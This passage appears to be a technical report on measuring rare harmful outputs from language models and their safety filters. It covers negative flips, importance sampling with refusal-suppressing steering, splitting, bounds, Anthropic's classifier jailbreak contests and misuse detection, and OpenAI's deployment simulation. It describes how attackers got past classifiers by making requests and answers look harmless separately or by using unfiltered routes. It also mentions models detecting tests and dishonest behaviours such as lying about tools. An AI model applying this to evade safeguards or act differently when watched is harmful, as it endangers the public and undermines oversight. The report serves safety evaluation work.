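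Even a few malicious approvals can matter when the target is close to zero. Suppose one in 1,000 training examples is a harmful output approved by a malicious curator, and the filter otherwise misses 5% of harmful outputs and blocks 2% of harmless ones. If the generator reproduces its training data exactly, its harmful share settles at about 0.105%, however many rounds follow. Replacing 10% of the training data with harmless reference examples would lower this only to about 0.094%. Reference data can gradually dilute the harmful outputs that pass through an ordinary blind spot, but malicious curators add new ones each round.

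Wei and Zhang likewise found that real pictures brought the class proportions closer to those of the real data but did not restore the users' preferences. They also doubted that a developer could solve the problem by discarding unusual labels. Attackers can choose labels that look normal, and the discarded labels may be the honest opinions of a minority.

### Telling new failures from old ones

A failure first seen in round ten may have been possible in round one. Redwood's attacks on its final filter also worked on earlier versions, which suggests this is common. But retraining had hardly changed that filter, so it was unlikely to have created new faults.

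To find out whether a failure is new, a developer can save every version of the filter and run each failure through all of them. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) introduced a measure for this kind of comparison. An example that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong is a negative flip, and the negative flip rate is the share of all examples that flip this way. Suppose that two versions of a filter check the same 1,000 harmful outputs:

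| | New filter blocks | New filter misses |
|---|---|---|
| **Old filter blocked** | 942 | 8 |
| **Old filter missed** | 38 | 12 |

The false negative rate has fallen from 5% to 2%, and the negative flip rate is 0.8%. *Measuring and Reducing Model Update Regression in Structured Prediction for NLP* (2022) divides the negative flip rate by the new model's error rate to give the share of its errors that the old model did not make. Here that share is 40%, so the update introduced 8 of the 20 remaining failures even though it improved the model overall.

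Negative flips are common in other language tasks. *MUSCLE* (2024) found them in many language model updates, at rates above 60% in the worst cases. They were more common when the overall improvement was small, and especially common in summaries, where a slight drop in a continuous score can count as a flip. *Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (2024) describes a similar problem with attacks, where an updated model can fail on inputs that the old one resisted. *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023) reports that flips occur even when the old training data is kept, but that blending the old model's parameters with the new one's reduced them by up to a factor of three without losing the gain in accuracy.

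Some flips, where the new filter misses an output that the old one caught, have nothing to do with the repair. *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!* (2021) found them in text classifiers after even the slightest changes to training. Attackers who search for outputs that the newest filter misses will tend to find some of these chance flips too. To estimate how many failures are due to chance, the developer can retrain the new filter on the same data, repair included, from a different random starting point, then test this copy on the failures. If the old filter catches 40% of them and the copy catches 35%, chance alone could explain most of the apparently new failures, so the developer has little evidence that the repair caused them. The filters should also be compared at thresholds that block the same share of harmless outputs, because a looser threshold alone can make old weaknesses look new.

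Testing earlier generators takes more work because their outputs are partly random. If a new generator gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 1,000 tries, 100 harmless answers from the old one are almost no evidence that the old rate was lower. By the rule of three, the developer needs about 3,000 harmless answers in a row to show that with 95% confidence.

Retraining the generator can also expose a weakness that the filter has always had. For example, a retrained generator may start to write recipes with brand names. Every version of the filter would have passed these recipes, but earlier generators almost never wrote them. Running the recipes through the old filters would make the failure look old, while sampling from the old generators would show that retraining had made it common. The developer should train the filter to catch brand names and find out what in the generator's training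 rewarded them.

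## Estimating probabilities too small to count

If a generator gives a harmful answer to a prompt once in 100 million tries, a developer would need to generate hundreds of millions of outputs for that one prompt to tell by counting whether a repair has lowered the rate. A developer with access to the model's internals can instead calculate the probability of a given answer. Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assign a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the answer's tokens gives the exact chance that the model would write it.

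### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling draws outputs from a second model, the proposal, which fails more often than the real one. Let p(x) be the probability that the real model writes output x, and q(x) the probability that the proposal writes it. Let h(x) be 1 if the judge finds x harmful and 0 otherwise. The developer draws n outputs from the proposal and calculates

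estimate = (1/n) × the sum of h(x)·p(x)/q(x) over the n outputs

A harmful output that the proposal produces 5,000 times as often as the real model does counts as one five-thousandth of a failure. The estimate is right on average as long as the proposal can produce every harmful output that the real model can.

Suppose that 100 answers in a million recommend the toxic cleaning mixture, of which 20 name bleach and 80 use a brand name. Under the proposal, 10% of answers name bleach and 40% use the brand name, so both kinds are 5,000 times as common. Of 1,000 answers sampled from the proposal, about 500 will be harmful. Counting each as 1/5,000 of a failure gives an estimate close to the true rate of one in 10,000, with a typical error of about 3%. Plain counting would need about ten million answers to be as precise.

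A proposal that amplifies only some failures can give a badly wrong estimate. Suppose half of its answers name bleach, but only one in a million uses the brand name. In 99.9% of runs, the developer's 1,000 outputs will contain no brand-name recipe, and the estimate will be about one in 50,000, five times too low. In the remaining 0.1%, a single brand-name recipe counts as 80 failures and raises the estimate to 8%. The estimate is still correct on average, but a developer who does one run will almost certainly underestimate the risk.

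Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into two parts. If r is the share of the proposal's outputs that are harmful, their result amounts to

squared relative error = (1 − r + D)/(r·n)

where D measures how unevenly the proposal amplifies different harmful outputs. In the good proposal D is zero. In the bad one it is about 320,000, and the typical error is 25 times the probability itself. The developer can't see this in the sample, because the 999 misleading runs all suggest an error of about 3%.

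Even amplification is difficult for long answers, because the ratio p/q is the product of the ratios for every token. If one model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 10% higher than the other model does, its probability for the whole answer is about 14,000 times higher.

### Steering a model towards harmful answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) built proposals by steering, or changing a model's internal activations while it writes. They averaged the activations for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones, then used the difference to find a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction makes the model refuse less often. To keep the proposal close to the original model, they could blend the token probabilities of the steered and original models, or let the original take over after the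 first few tokens. Every token after the switch has a ratio of 1, so it adds nothing to the error. They searched over these settings using a tenth of the prompts and picked one proposal for each model.

Researchers tested five models on 313 undisguised harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most likely next token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When it sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Some requests produced a harmful answer only after 10,000 or more samples. Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than Qwen2.5-7B with few samples, but less safe after about 1,000 samples per request.

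Importance sampling matched the results of plain counting with 5% to 10% as many samples. For example, 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, while counting used 10,000 samples. The method also worked for flattery and invented facts, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

The counts used as the true values were imprecise. One harmful answer in 10,000 is compatible with a true rate from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800. The comparison also left out every request for which plain sampling found no harmful answer, about four in five requests for Olmo-3-7B. Some published estimates, such as about one in 200 billion for Phi-4, are far below anything the counts could confirm.

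Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase the requests, without trying to make them more effective at drawing out harmful answers. For one request, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful answer from about one in a million to 19%. Directly sampling answers to the worst rewordings confirmed that they produced harmful answers much more often. A tiny probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when another user asks for the same thing in different words.

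The method requires access to the model's internals, examples of harmful and harmless requests, and a judge. It is poorly suited to finding kinds of harm that nobody specified, because a direction based on refusals may not amplify a harm that the model never learned to refuse. The judge also can count only the harms it recognises.

### Training the proposal

Yang and colleagues changed the model's parameters instead of its activations. Their method repeatedly samples outputs from the current proposal and adjusts the proposal to raise a score that tends to be high when the failure occurs. A penalty keeps the proposal close to the original model and becomes stronger when the ratios p/q vary too much.

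The score can be cruder than the definition of failure. If the failure is an AI agent gaining extra permissions and then deleting data, the score might reward any attempt to issue the delete command. Attempts made without the extra permissions only waste samples, because the judge rejects them. A score that misses some ways of deleting data is much worse, because the proposal may then almost never produce them. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that the penalty cannot recover these failures, and that roughly equal ratios among the observed outputs do not prove that the proposal covers the others.

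Tests of the method covered more than 300 events with independently estimated probabilities, some as low as one in a billion, using models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters. In the most easily checked group, events defined by whether particular tokens appeared, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as counting for probabilities below one in ten million, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate from the smaller model, 95% of estimates were typically within a factor of 16 of the true value. An event with a true rate of one in 100 million might therefore get an estimate anywhere from one in 1.6 billion to one in 6 million. That is precise enough to rule out a rate of one in 10,000, but not to tell whether a repair has halved the rate.

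### Splitting a tiny probability into stages

Multilevel splitting breaks a rare event into stages that are each fairly common. If every failure has to pass through stages 1 to K in order, then

P(failure) = P(stage 1) × P(stage 2, given stage 1) × … × P(failure, given stage K)

Suppose that one draft in 100 starts to suggest combining cleaning products, one in 100 of those brings up bleach and vinegar, and one in 100 of those recommends the mixture. The probability of a harmful answer is then one in a million. The developer generates 10,000 openings, and about 100 reach the first stage. The developer copies each of those drafts 100 times and lets the model continue, which gives 10,000 new drafts, of which about 100 reach the second stage. Another round of copying produces about 100 harmful answers. Multiplying the three observed shares gives an estimate of about one in a million from 30,000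 partly written drafts. The estimate's typical error is about 17% if all drafts that reach a given stage are equally likely to reach the next. A sample of 30,000 ordinary answers would have a 97% chance of containing no harmful ones.

Every kind of failure must be able to pass through all the stages. A recipe that recommends two branded sprays without seeming to combine anything would drop out at the first stage, so the estimate would omit its probability.

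An adaptive version sets the stages automatically. It scores a population of samples by how close they are to failure, discards the lowest-scoring ones and copies the rest to restore the original number. It then changes the copies at random, rejecting any change that takes a copy below the current cutoff, and repeats until the cutoff reaches failure. If 40% survive each time, estimating a one-in-a-billion probability takes 23 stages.

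### Testing the estimates on very small models

Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton set an early benchmark for such estimates in 2024. They fed random text to small language models and estimated the probability that a particular token would be the model's top prediction. In their setup, the input is random, whereas in the methods above the prompt is fixed and the output varies.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies adaptive splitting to this benchmark, using models with one, two and four layers and target tokens with probabilities from one in 100,000 to one in a billion. The method changes the last layer's activations instead of the text, which is easier because activations can vary smoothly. The score is the target token's lead over its strongest competitor, and the event occurs when that lead rises above zero.

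They compared it with three methods from Wu and Hilton. Two of these search for inputs that trigger the target token. For the rarest tokens, they often found none and so estimated the probability as zero. The third, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts and recombines parts from different inputs as though they were independent. This turns n activations into n² artificial ones, but QLD tends to overestimate the smallest probabilities.

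Parulekar and Liu ranked the methods by a penalty equal to the integral of (t − v)/(t + ε)^α from the true probability v to the estimate. The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is zero, and α sets how heavily underestimates are penalized relative to overestimates. At α = 1.5, an estimate ten times too low receives about the same penalty as one ten times too high. At α = 2, the underestimate's penalty is nearly five times the overestimate's. The researchers also weighted the penalties so that the same relative error counts about equally however small the true probability is. The table shows average penalties, where lower is better.

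| Penalty | Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal (α = 1.5) | Splitting | 17 | 51 | 28 |
| Equal (α = 1.5) | QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | Splitting | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |
| Heavier for underestimates (α = 2) | QLD | 8 | 2,017 | 857 |

Splitting is usually closer to the truth, but it occasionally gives severe underestimates, which makes it the worse choice for ruling out a danger. Part of its lead under the equal penalty disappeared when Parulekar and Liu removed the targets with the least reliable true values. Those values came from 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times.

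Repeating an estimate does not reveal its error, because five runs for the same token usually agreed closely. Across tokens, the errors had a standard deviation of 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 to more than 1,000. The worst underestimates seem to come from a wrong assumption about how often extreme activations occur. In a small test on the hardest type of input, assuming a normal distribution made 11 of 12 estimates at least a thousand times too low. Assuming a distribution with more extreme values reduced the number of such underestimates to one.

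The developer must name the target token in advance, so this method cannot discover an unspecified harm. Some activations it reaches may not correspond to any real text. Parulekar and Liu presented their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not as a safety certificate. They did not test the method on larger models or on whole answers.

### Splitting unfinished answers

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, applied a form of splitting to ordinary generated text. Their method pauses at set points and groups the unfinished answers, first by the model's internal activations and later by a harmfulness score. It then gives each group about the same number of copies, so rare and promising openings get more continuations. Each copy carries a weight, and copying leaves each group's total weight unchanged. Openings that look harmless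 can therefore still contribute to the estimate, and the estimate is correct on average however the developer forms the groups.

Good grouping still matters for precision. On one story prompt, a small model wrote a toxic continuation about 12 times in a million. The best grouping was about twice as efficient as plain counting, while random grouping was less than a fifth as efficient as counting. Over 40 runs of 14,336 samples each, the best grouping's estimates averaged close to the reference value, but their standard deviation was larger than the probability being estimated. By the same calculation, the steering method was about 0.6 times as efficient as counting on this prompt. The large efficiency gains reported for importance sampling evidently depend on the prompt and on how well the proposal fits it.

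Splitting had a clearer advantage when the definition of harm changed. Liu and colleagues loosened the toxicity threshold after sampling, which raised the true probability on another prompt from 44 to 289 in a million. With the old samples, splitting estimated about 285 in a million, while the steering method estimated 121 because its samples were concentrated on the original, narrower kind of toxicity. A developer who learns of a new harm can therefore reassess old samples from splitting, although a rare harm unrelated to the original score may not appear in them.

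### Forecasting from a small set of prompts

Estimates for single prompts do not show how bad the worst prompt will be among millions. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics used to predict events such as record floods, extrapolates from the largest values in a sample to larger values that the sample does not contain. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose chance of a harmful answer is at most τ, the probability that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

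1 − F(τ)ⁿ

Suppose that among 1,000 test prompts, 100 have a chance above one in a million of producing a harmful output, ten have a chance above one in 100,000, and one has a chance above one in 10,000. Prompts become ten times rarer with each tenfold increase in the chance of harm. If this pattern continues, one prompt in a million has a chance above 10%, and a deployment that receives a million prompts has a 63% chance of receiving at least one such prompt.

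In 2025, Jones and colleagues, who defined the worst-query risk described earlier, used this approach to forecast from small test sets to much larger sets of prompts. They worked with versions of Claude 3 and 3.5. According to Angell and colleagues, measuring each prompt's risk by sampling took too much compute, so Jones and colleagues instead used the probability of one fixed harmful answer written in advance. Calculating that probability takes little compute, but it leaves out the other ways the model could cause the same harm.

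Angell and colleagues replaced this substitute with their own estimates. They used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst risk among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test is much easier than forecasting for a deployed system, because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first and both contained rewordings of the same 309 requests.

Forecasting requires test prompts that resemble those in deployment and a pattern that continues beyond the data. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains an unusual phrase that makes the model give a harmful answer half the time. A test set of 1,000 prompts would almost certainly contain none of these. Extending the pattern in the example would then give an 18% chance that a million prompts include one this dangerous, when about ten of them would be. Like the other methods, forecasting covers only harms the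 developer has chosen to measure.

### Bounds from above and below

All of these methods may underestimate the rate. To support a claim that a rate is near zero, a developer needs an upper bound. One way to find it is to treat all possible answers as a tree in which each branch adds a token, then explore the tree and add up the probabilities of the finished answers.

*BEAVER* (2025) uses such a tree to bound the probability that a model's answer obeys a rule. Suppose that, among the finished answers explored so far, those that obey the rule have a total probability of 97% and those that break it have a total of 0.1%. The unexplored branches hold the remaining 2.9%, so the chance of a violation is between 0.1% and 3%. Exploring more branches can only narrow this range. The upper limit is valid even if nobody has imagined how the model might break the rule, but harm that the rule does not cover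 still counts as compliance.

Checking enough of the tree of possible answers is difficult. To show that the chance of a violation is at most one in a million, the developer must confirm that answers with a total probability of at least 99.9999% obey the rule. If the most likely token has a 90% chance at each of 100 steps, the most likely answer has a probability of only about one in 38,000. The developer would therefore need to check at least tens of thousands of complete answers for one prompt, and probably vastly more, because most of the others are much less likely.

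*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) also gives upper and lower bounds, in this case on the probability that a model reaches a specified state. The model it studies writes plans for engineering tasks and got every sequence in its test set right. That score does not measure how much probability the model gives to unlikely alternatives, which random sampling will eventually select.

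*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) gives a guaranteed lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer, but no guaranteed upper bound. The method explores the branches that seem most likely to become harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. For one prompt to a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, the lower bound was four in ten million. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harmful answers, which gave an upper limit of about 5% at 95% confidence. The true rate could be anywhere between those two figures.

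A lower bound can prove that a system misses its target, but a tiny lower bound is no evidence of safety, because the search may have missed most of the harmful branches. Nazeri and colleagues' rules for harm were mostly short lists of forbidden terms. Even so, the search unexpectedly found an odd, unlikely token, "IAA", after which the model gave harmful answers.

### Using the estimates in the next round

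To apply these methods to a filtered system, the developer counts a draft as a failure only if the judge finds it harmful and the filter passes it. For a given prompt, the residual rate is the probability of such a failure divided by the share of all drafts that pass. The proposal should then produce harmful drafts that pass the filter, because a model steered to be openly harmful may mostly write drafts that the filter blocks.

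The ratios p/q also help the developer decide what to repair first. If a proposal produces two kinds of failure equally often, but the real model produces one of them a hundred times as often as the other, the ratios for that kind will be a hundred times as large on average. The developer can rank prompts in a similar way by multiplying each prompt's estimated risk by its share of ordinary traffic. Nazeri and colleagues suggested training the model further on the harmful answers their search finds.

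Reading the samples can reveal what rare failures have in common. In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), Dorman, Gillman and colleagues looked for hard-to-read text from a small model trained on children's stories. Their program repeatedly cut a story at a random point, had the model write a new ending, and favoured endings with higher reading-difficulty scores. Many of the most extreme stories kept repeating the same fragment, as in a name that began "Trurururu". Counting repeated tokens takes much less computation than scoring a finished story, so it could be an early filter. The approach needs a score that rises gradually as the text gets closer to the failure. Yang and colleagues found that this approach produced no examples of events much rarer than one in 100,000.

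A filter trained on such samples needs a separate test, because the samples show only the failures that the search made common. The proposal in the earlier example names bleach in half of its answers and almost never uses the brand name. If the developer trains the filter on its outputs, the filter may learn to catch every recipe that names bleach. If it does, running the same proposal again will give an estimate of zero in 999 runs out of 1,000, even though the true rate has fallen only from 100 to 80 in a million. The filter might also have learned to recognise the style of a steered model, much as Redwood's filter may have learned the style of its contractors. A differently built proposal or ordinary outputs not used in training might expose the remaining failures. In this example, a sample of 37,500 ordinary outputs would have a 95% chance of containing at least one brand-name recipe.

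## What deployed systems show

Researchers have tested most methods for estimating tiny probabilities on small models or single prompts. Companies that run large services can also observe how their filters and generators perform with real customers and determined attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have published some of the most detailed records. Anthropic has tested two generations of the same filter, so its figures show what a round of repair achieved on a commercial system.

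### How one filter's failures shaped the next

Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that block information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their training begins with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Claude uses the list to write many example requests and answers, and the developers vary these by translating them and imitating the style of known jailbreaks. The developers then train one classifier on the examples to check requests and another to check answers. When a new kind of attack appears, they can amend the constitution and generate new training data from it.

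In a two-month contest, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking a prototype, but none found a universal jailbreak, defined here as a single method that would draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. The prototype refused too many harmless requests and needed too much computing power, so Anthropic built a lighter version and let the public attack it for a week in February 2025, with eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days. Four participants did so in the last two, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be universal.

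Further testing showed that an attacker could make the request and the answer look harmless separately, because each classifier checked only one side of the conversation. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes replacing them with a single classifier that evaluates the answer together with the request. This made attacks harder but increased the filter's computation by half, so the developers added a first classifier that needs less computation and passes on only the suspicious exchanges.

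In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the internal activations that Claude computes anyway as it writes. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. If the probe fails to send on a share m₁ of harmful exchanges, and the second stage passes a share m₂ of those it receives, the whole system misses

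m₁ + (1 − m₁)·m₂

The second stage can't catch anything the probe misses, so the probe needs a much lower threshold for raising an alarm than a filter that blocks answers on its own. A lower threshold is workable because a false alarm at this stage only uses some extra computing.

The combination also works because the two parts make somewhat different mistakes. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested it on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. The second classifier's scores agreed less closely with the probe's than with those of another separate classifier, and averaging the probe's and second classifier's scores stopped more attacks than using either alone. The researchers chose the weights for the average on the same exchanges they used for the test, which usually makes results look better than they are, but equal weights did nearly as well.

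### Vulnerabilities, refusals and computing cost

Cunningham and colleagues compared four of the designs by paying outsiders to attack them. The team counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one method drew answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

| Design | Attack attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Vulnerabilities per million attempts | Share of production queries refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
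|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 695,000 | 13 | 18.7 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier that reads both | 226,000 | 2 | 8.8 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Cheaper first stage added | 569,000 | 5 | 8.8 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 5.1 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The final version had the lowest rate of vulnerabilities, but with only one found in 198,000 attempts, this is weak evidence that it was better than the old design. At the old design's rate, that many attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The evidence for reading both sides of the conversation is stronger if we pool the three newer designs, which had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts. If they were no better than the old design, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

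The test conditions differed across designs. The designs guarded different Claude models, and for the last two, the researchers replaced four of the eight questions, gave attackers sample questions with the marking criteria, and raised the top reward to $35,000. They intended these changes to make the attackers more effective, so the table may understate the improvement.

Anthropic's announcement of the new system describes an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the two numbers measure different things. The 0.38% was the difference in refusal rates between a guarded and an unguarded model in a sample of 5,000 conversations. That is about 19 extra refusals, too few to be statistically significant. The 0.05% was the share of queries that the new filter flagged during a month of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The like-for-like figures in the table are 0.073% and 0.050%, a drop of about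 a third. Some of the refused queries were presumably harmful, so the share of harmless queries refused may be lower. Redwood's filter, by contrast, blocked about a quarter of harmless sentences.

Published figures for compute also have different baselines. The 2025 filter added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model alone. The final version uses 3.5% as much compute as the old design and would add about 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4. The paper's headline 40-fold reduction is relative to the single classifier that reads both sides, which used the most compute of the four. The reduction relative to the old design is about 29-fold.

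Here the feedback loop made attacks harder while reducing both refusals and costs, a better result than a simple trade-off would suggest. Most of the improvement came from changing the filter's design. Training the old filter on more examples might not have achieved the same result.

### Why hours without a break are not a failure rate

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that worked on all eight questions. If every hour had the same independent chance of success, the rule of three would give an upper bound of one universal jailbreak per 579 hours. But attackers learn as they go. In the 2025 demonstration, results from the first five days would have made the system look far safer than results from the last two.

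What attackers achieve in an hour also depends on their skill and tools. No contestant found a universal jailbreak for the design with the lower-compute first stage, but expert attackers outside the contest did, with considerable effort and automated tools. The final version faced 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour, so an hour of testing can include far more attempts than a person could write by hand.

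Even a reliable figure for the time needed to find a jailbreak would not measure how often attacks succeed afterwards. For example, a method might take 2,000 hours to discover and then work 90% of the time. The success rate may be close to zero until someone finds the method. Once the finder publishes it, anyone can copy it and succeed at that higher rate until the developer repairs the filter. The harm depends on how fast the method spreads and how quickly the developer notices.

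The contests differed from real use in ways that could raise or lower the figure. In the 2025 demonstration, an automatic grader told attackers at once whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone who wanted to build a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left its classifiers unchanged for the whole week, though in a real service it could investigate users who kept triggering them. But a real attacker may have more time, money or expertise than the contestants. In a 2025 report on its safeguards, Anthropic acknowledged that their effectiveness may change as attackers and defenders adapt to each other.

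### Reviewing conversations afterwards

When a filter blocks an answer, the attacker learns that the attempt failed. Anthropic has added a check that users don't see, described in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026). After each response, the system gives Claude a short instruction to assess the conversation. Claude reports whether the request was potentially harmful, what kind of harm it involved, how urgently a person should look at it and whether Claude refused. This takes little extra computing because the model has already processed the conversation.

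With Claude Fable 5, self-assessment flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, with a false positive rate of 1%. These percentages measure agreement with the stronger classifier, so harm that neither flags doesn't count as a miss, and harm that only self-assessment flags counts as a false positive.

As with the model judge described earlier, most flags are false alarms when harm is rare. If p is the share of all conversations that are harmful, the precision, or share of flags that are correct, is

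precision = 0.78p / (0.78p + 0.01(1 − p))

| Harmful conversations | Correct flags per million conversations | False alarms per million conversations | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7,800 | 9,900 | 44% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 780 | 9,990 | 7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 78 | 9,999 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 8 | 10,000 | 0.08% |

A precision measured on a test set with many harmful examples is therefore a poor guide to precision in ordinary use.

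Grouping flags by customer makes them more useful. 凤凰网's Chinese news report *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审！Anthropic自曝新动作，Claude已开始全天候暗中监视用户* (2026) describes a nightly process that collects each organisation's flags and refers accounts with several serious flags to the safety team. Suppose a harmless account has 20 conversations in a day, each with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm. The chance of three or more flags is about one in 1,000, whereas an account with 20 harmful conversations would almost certainly reach three. Grouping helps less if false alarms cluster, as they might for a novelist who writes about crime.

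In the same report's test of four model sizes, the share of harmful conversations caught rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, with the false positive rate held at 1%. When the developers removed all examples of fraud or of cyberattacks from the training data, the model still caught nearly as many of those cases. A filter that generalises this well could remove failure modes that nobody has labelled yet.

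Self-assessment performed much worse when the system used it to block conversations as they happened. Attacks still succeeded 54% of the time, down from 79%. Attackers could see which message had triggered the block and try another. Self-assessment is therefore better at finding misuse for people to act on than at preventing each harmful answer.

Since June 2026, one of Anthropic's methods has revealed large-scale misuse that its other methods had missed, according to Zhang and colleagues. In one case described by the Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网), a single customer accounted for more than 100,000 serious violations involving child abuse, which Anthropic reported to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Stopping one such customer could lower the average rate of harm more than many rounds of retraining.

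Discoveries of this kind do not establish a rate. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic says it chose the most notable and novel cases, not typical ones. It used what it learned from each to strengthen its safeguards, so the cases did become part of the feedback loop. But the number of cases reported depends on how hard the company looked and which ones it decided to publish.

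### Traffic that the filter never saw

All the figures above assume that the filter is running. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a gap that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological-weapons filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Claude and rate its answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they generated around 133 million exchanges. Many of the outside vendors that had hired them lacked screening that could have stopped even a fairly unsophisticated attacker.

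The cause was a setting intended only for internal use. It turned off both blocking and logging, so the gap left no flagged conversations to review and gave the feedback loop no failures to learn from. The gap covered December 2025, when Anthropic was measuring the final version's 0.05% refusal rate, but that measurement used other traffic and could not have revealed the gap.

If a share u of harmful outputs comes from traffic that bypasses the filter, the share that gets through is

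u + (1 − u)·FNR

If 5% of harmful outputs bypass the filter (u) and the filter misses 5% of the rest (the FNR), 9.75% get through. Cutting the FNR to 0.5% lowers this to about 5.5%, and even a perfect filter would leave 5%. Once the filter misses fewer harmful outputs than bypass it, training it further achieves very little. The formula may also underestimate how many get through, because attackers who learn of an unfiltered route will move to it, which raises u.

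Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had written on the platforms during the gap. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attack exercises. That left 62 transcripts that could have been real misuse, among 133 million exchanges. This suggests there was little misuse, though it relies on one model's judgement, and the filter played no part in that outcome. Anthropic acknowledged that before April 2026 a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors.

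Smaller faults can have the same effect. During development, Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let attacks through no matter how good the classifiers were. They recommended testing the whole system end to end, because testing the classifier alone will not find such bugs.

### Replaying real conversations through a new model

Logs record harm only after it has reached users. OpenAI's Deployment Simulation, the source of the rates for ordinary traffic quoted at the start of this report, is meant to predict those rates before a model's release. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next answer.

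The researchers then ran an automated search of the new answers for unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. For each known kind, they wrote fixed instructions and had a GPT-5 model use them to judge the answers. The share of replayed answers that the judge flagged was the forecast. After release, the same judge applied the same instructions to the new model's real answers, so the researchers could check how close the forecast was.

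The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026, and tracked 20 categories. Eleven covered harmful content and unhealthy interactions, such as harassment and encouraging emotional dependence. The other nine mostly covered dishonest behaviour, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

The researchers registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. They therefore made the final forecasts without knowing the outcome, although the model was already in use. For the earlier models, they made forecasts after the results were known, so they could more easily have adjusted the method to fit those results, even unintentionally.

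Another advantage of replayed conversations is that models rarely recognise them as tests. When asked to tell evaluations from real use, GPT-5.2 classified at least 98.9% of the material from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.1% of replayed conversations and 5.4% of real ones. If a model behaves better when it detects a test, conventional tests could overstate its safety, and replaying real conversations greatly reduces that risk.

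### How close the forecasts came

OpenAI reported a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. That is accurate enough to distinguish a common problem from a rare one, but not to confirm that a fix has lowered a rate by a fifth.

The simulation usually predicted the direction of large changes correctly. Three releases and nine categories of harmful content gave 27 comparisons between successive models. In 13 of these, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and the simulation got the direction right in 12. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose by two-thirds. Tests with deliberately difficult prompts got the direction right in 7 of the 13. With so few cases, the 95% interval for the simulation's accuracy runs from 64% to almost 100%.

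A much simpler forecast is to assume that the new model's rates will equal the old one's. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did not beat this baseline overall. Some of the results, per 100,000 answers, were:

| Category | Previous model's rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
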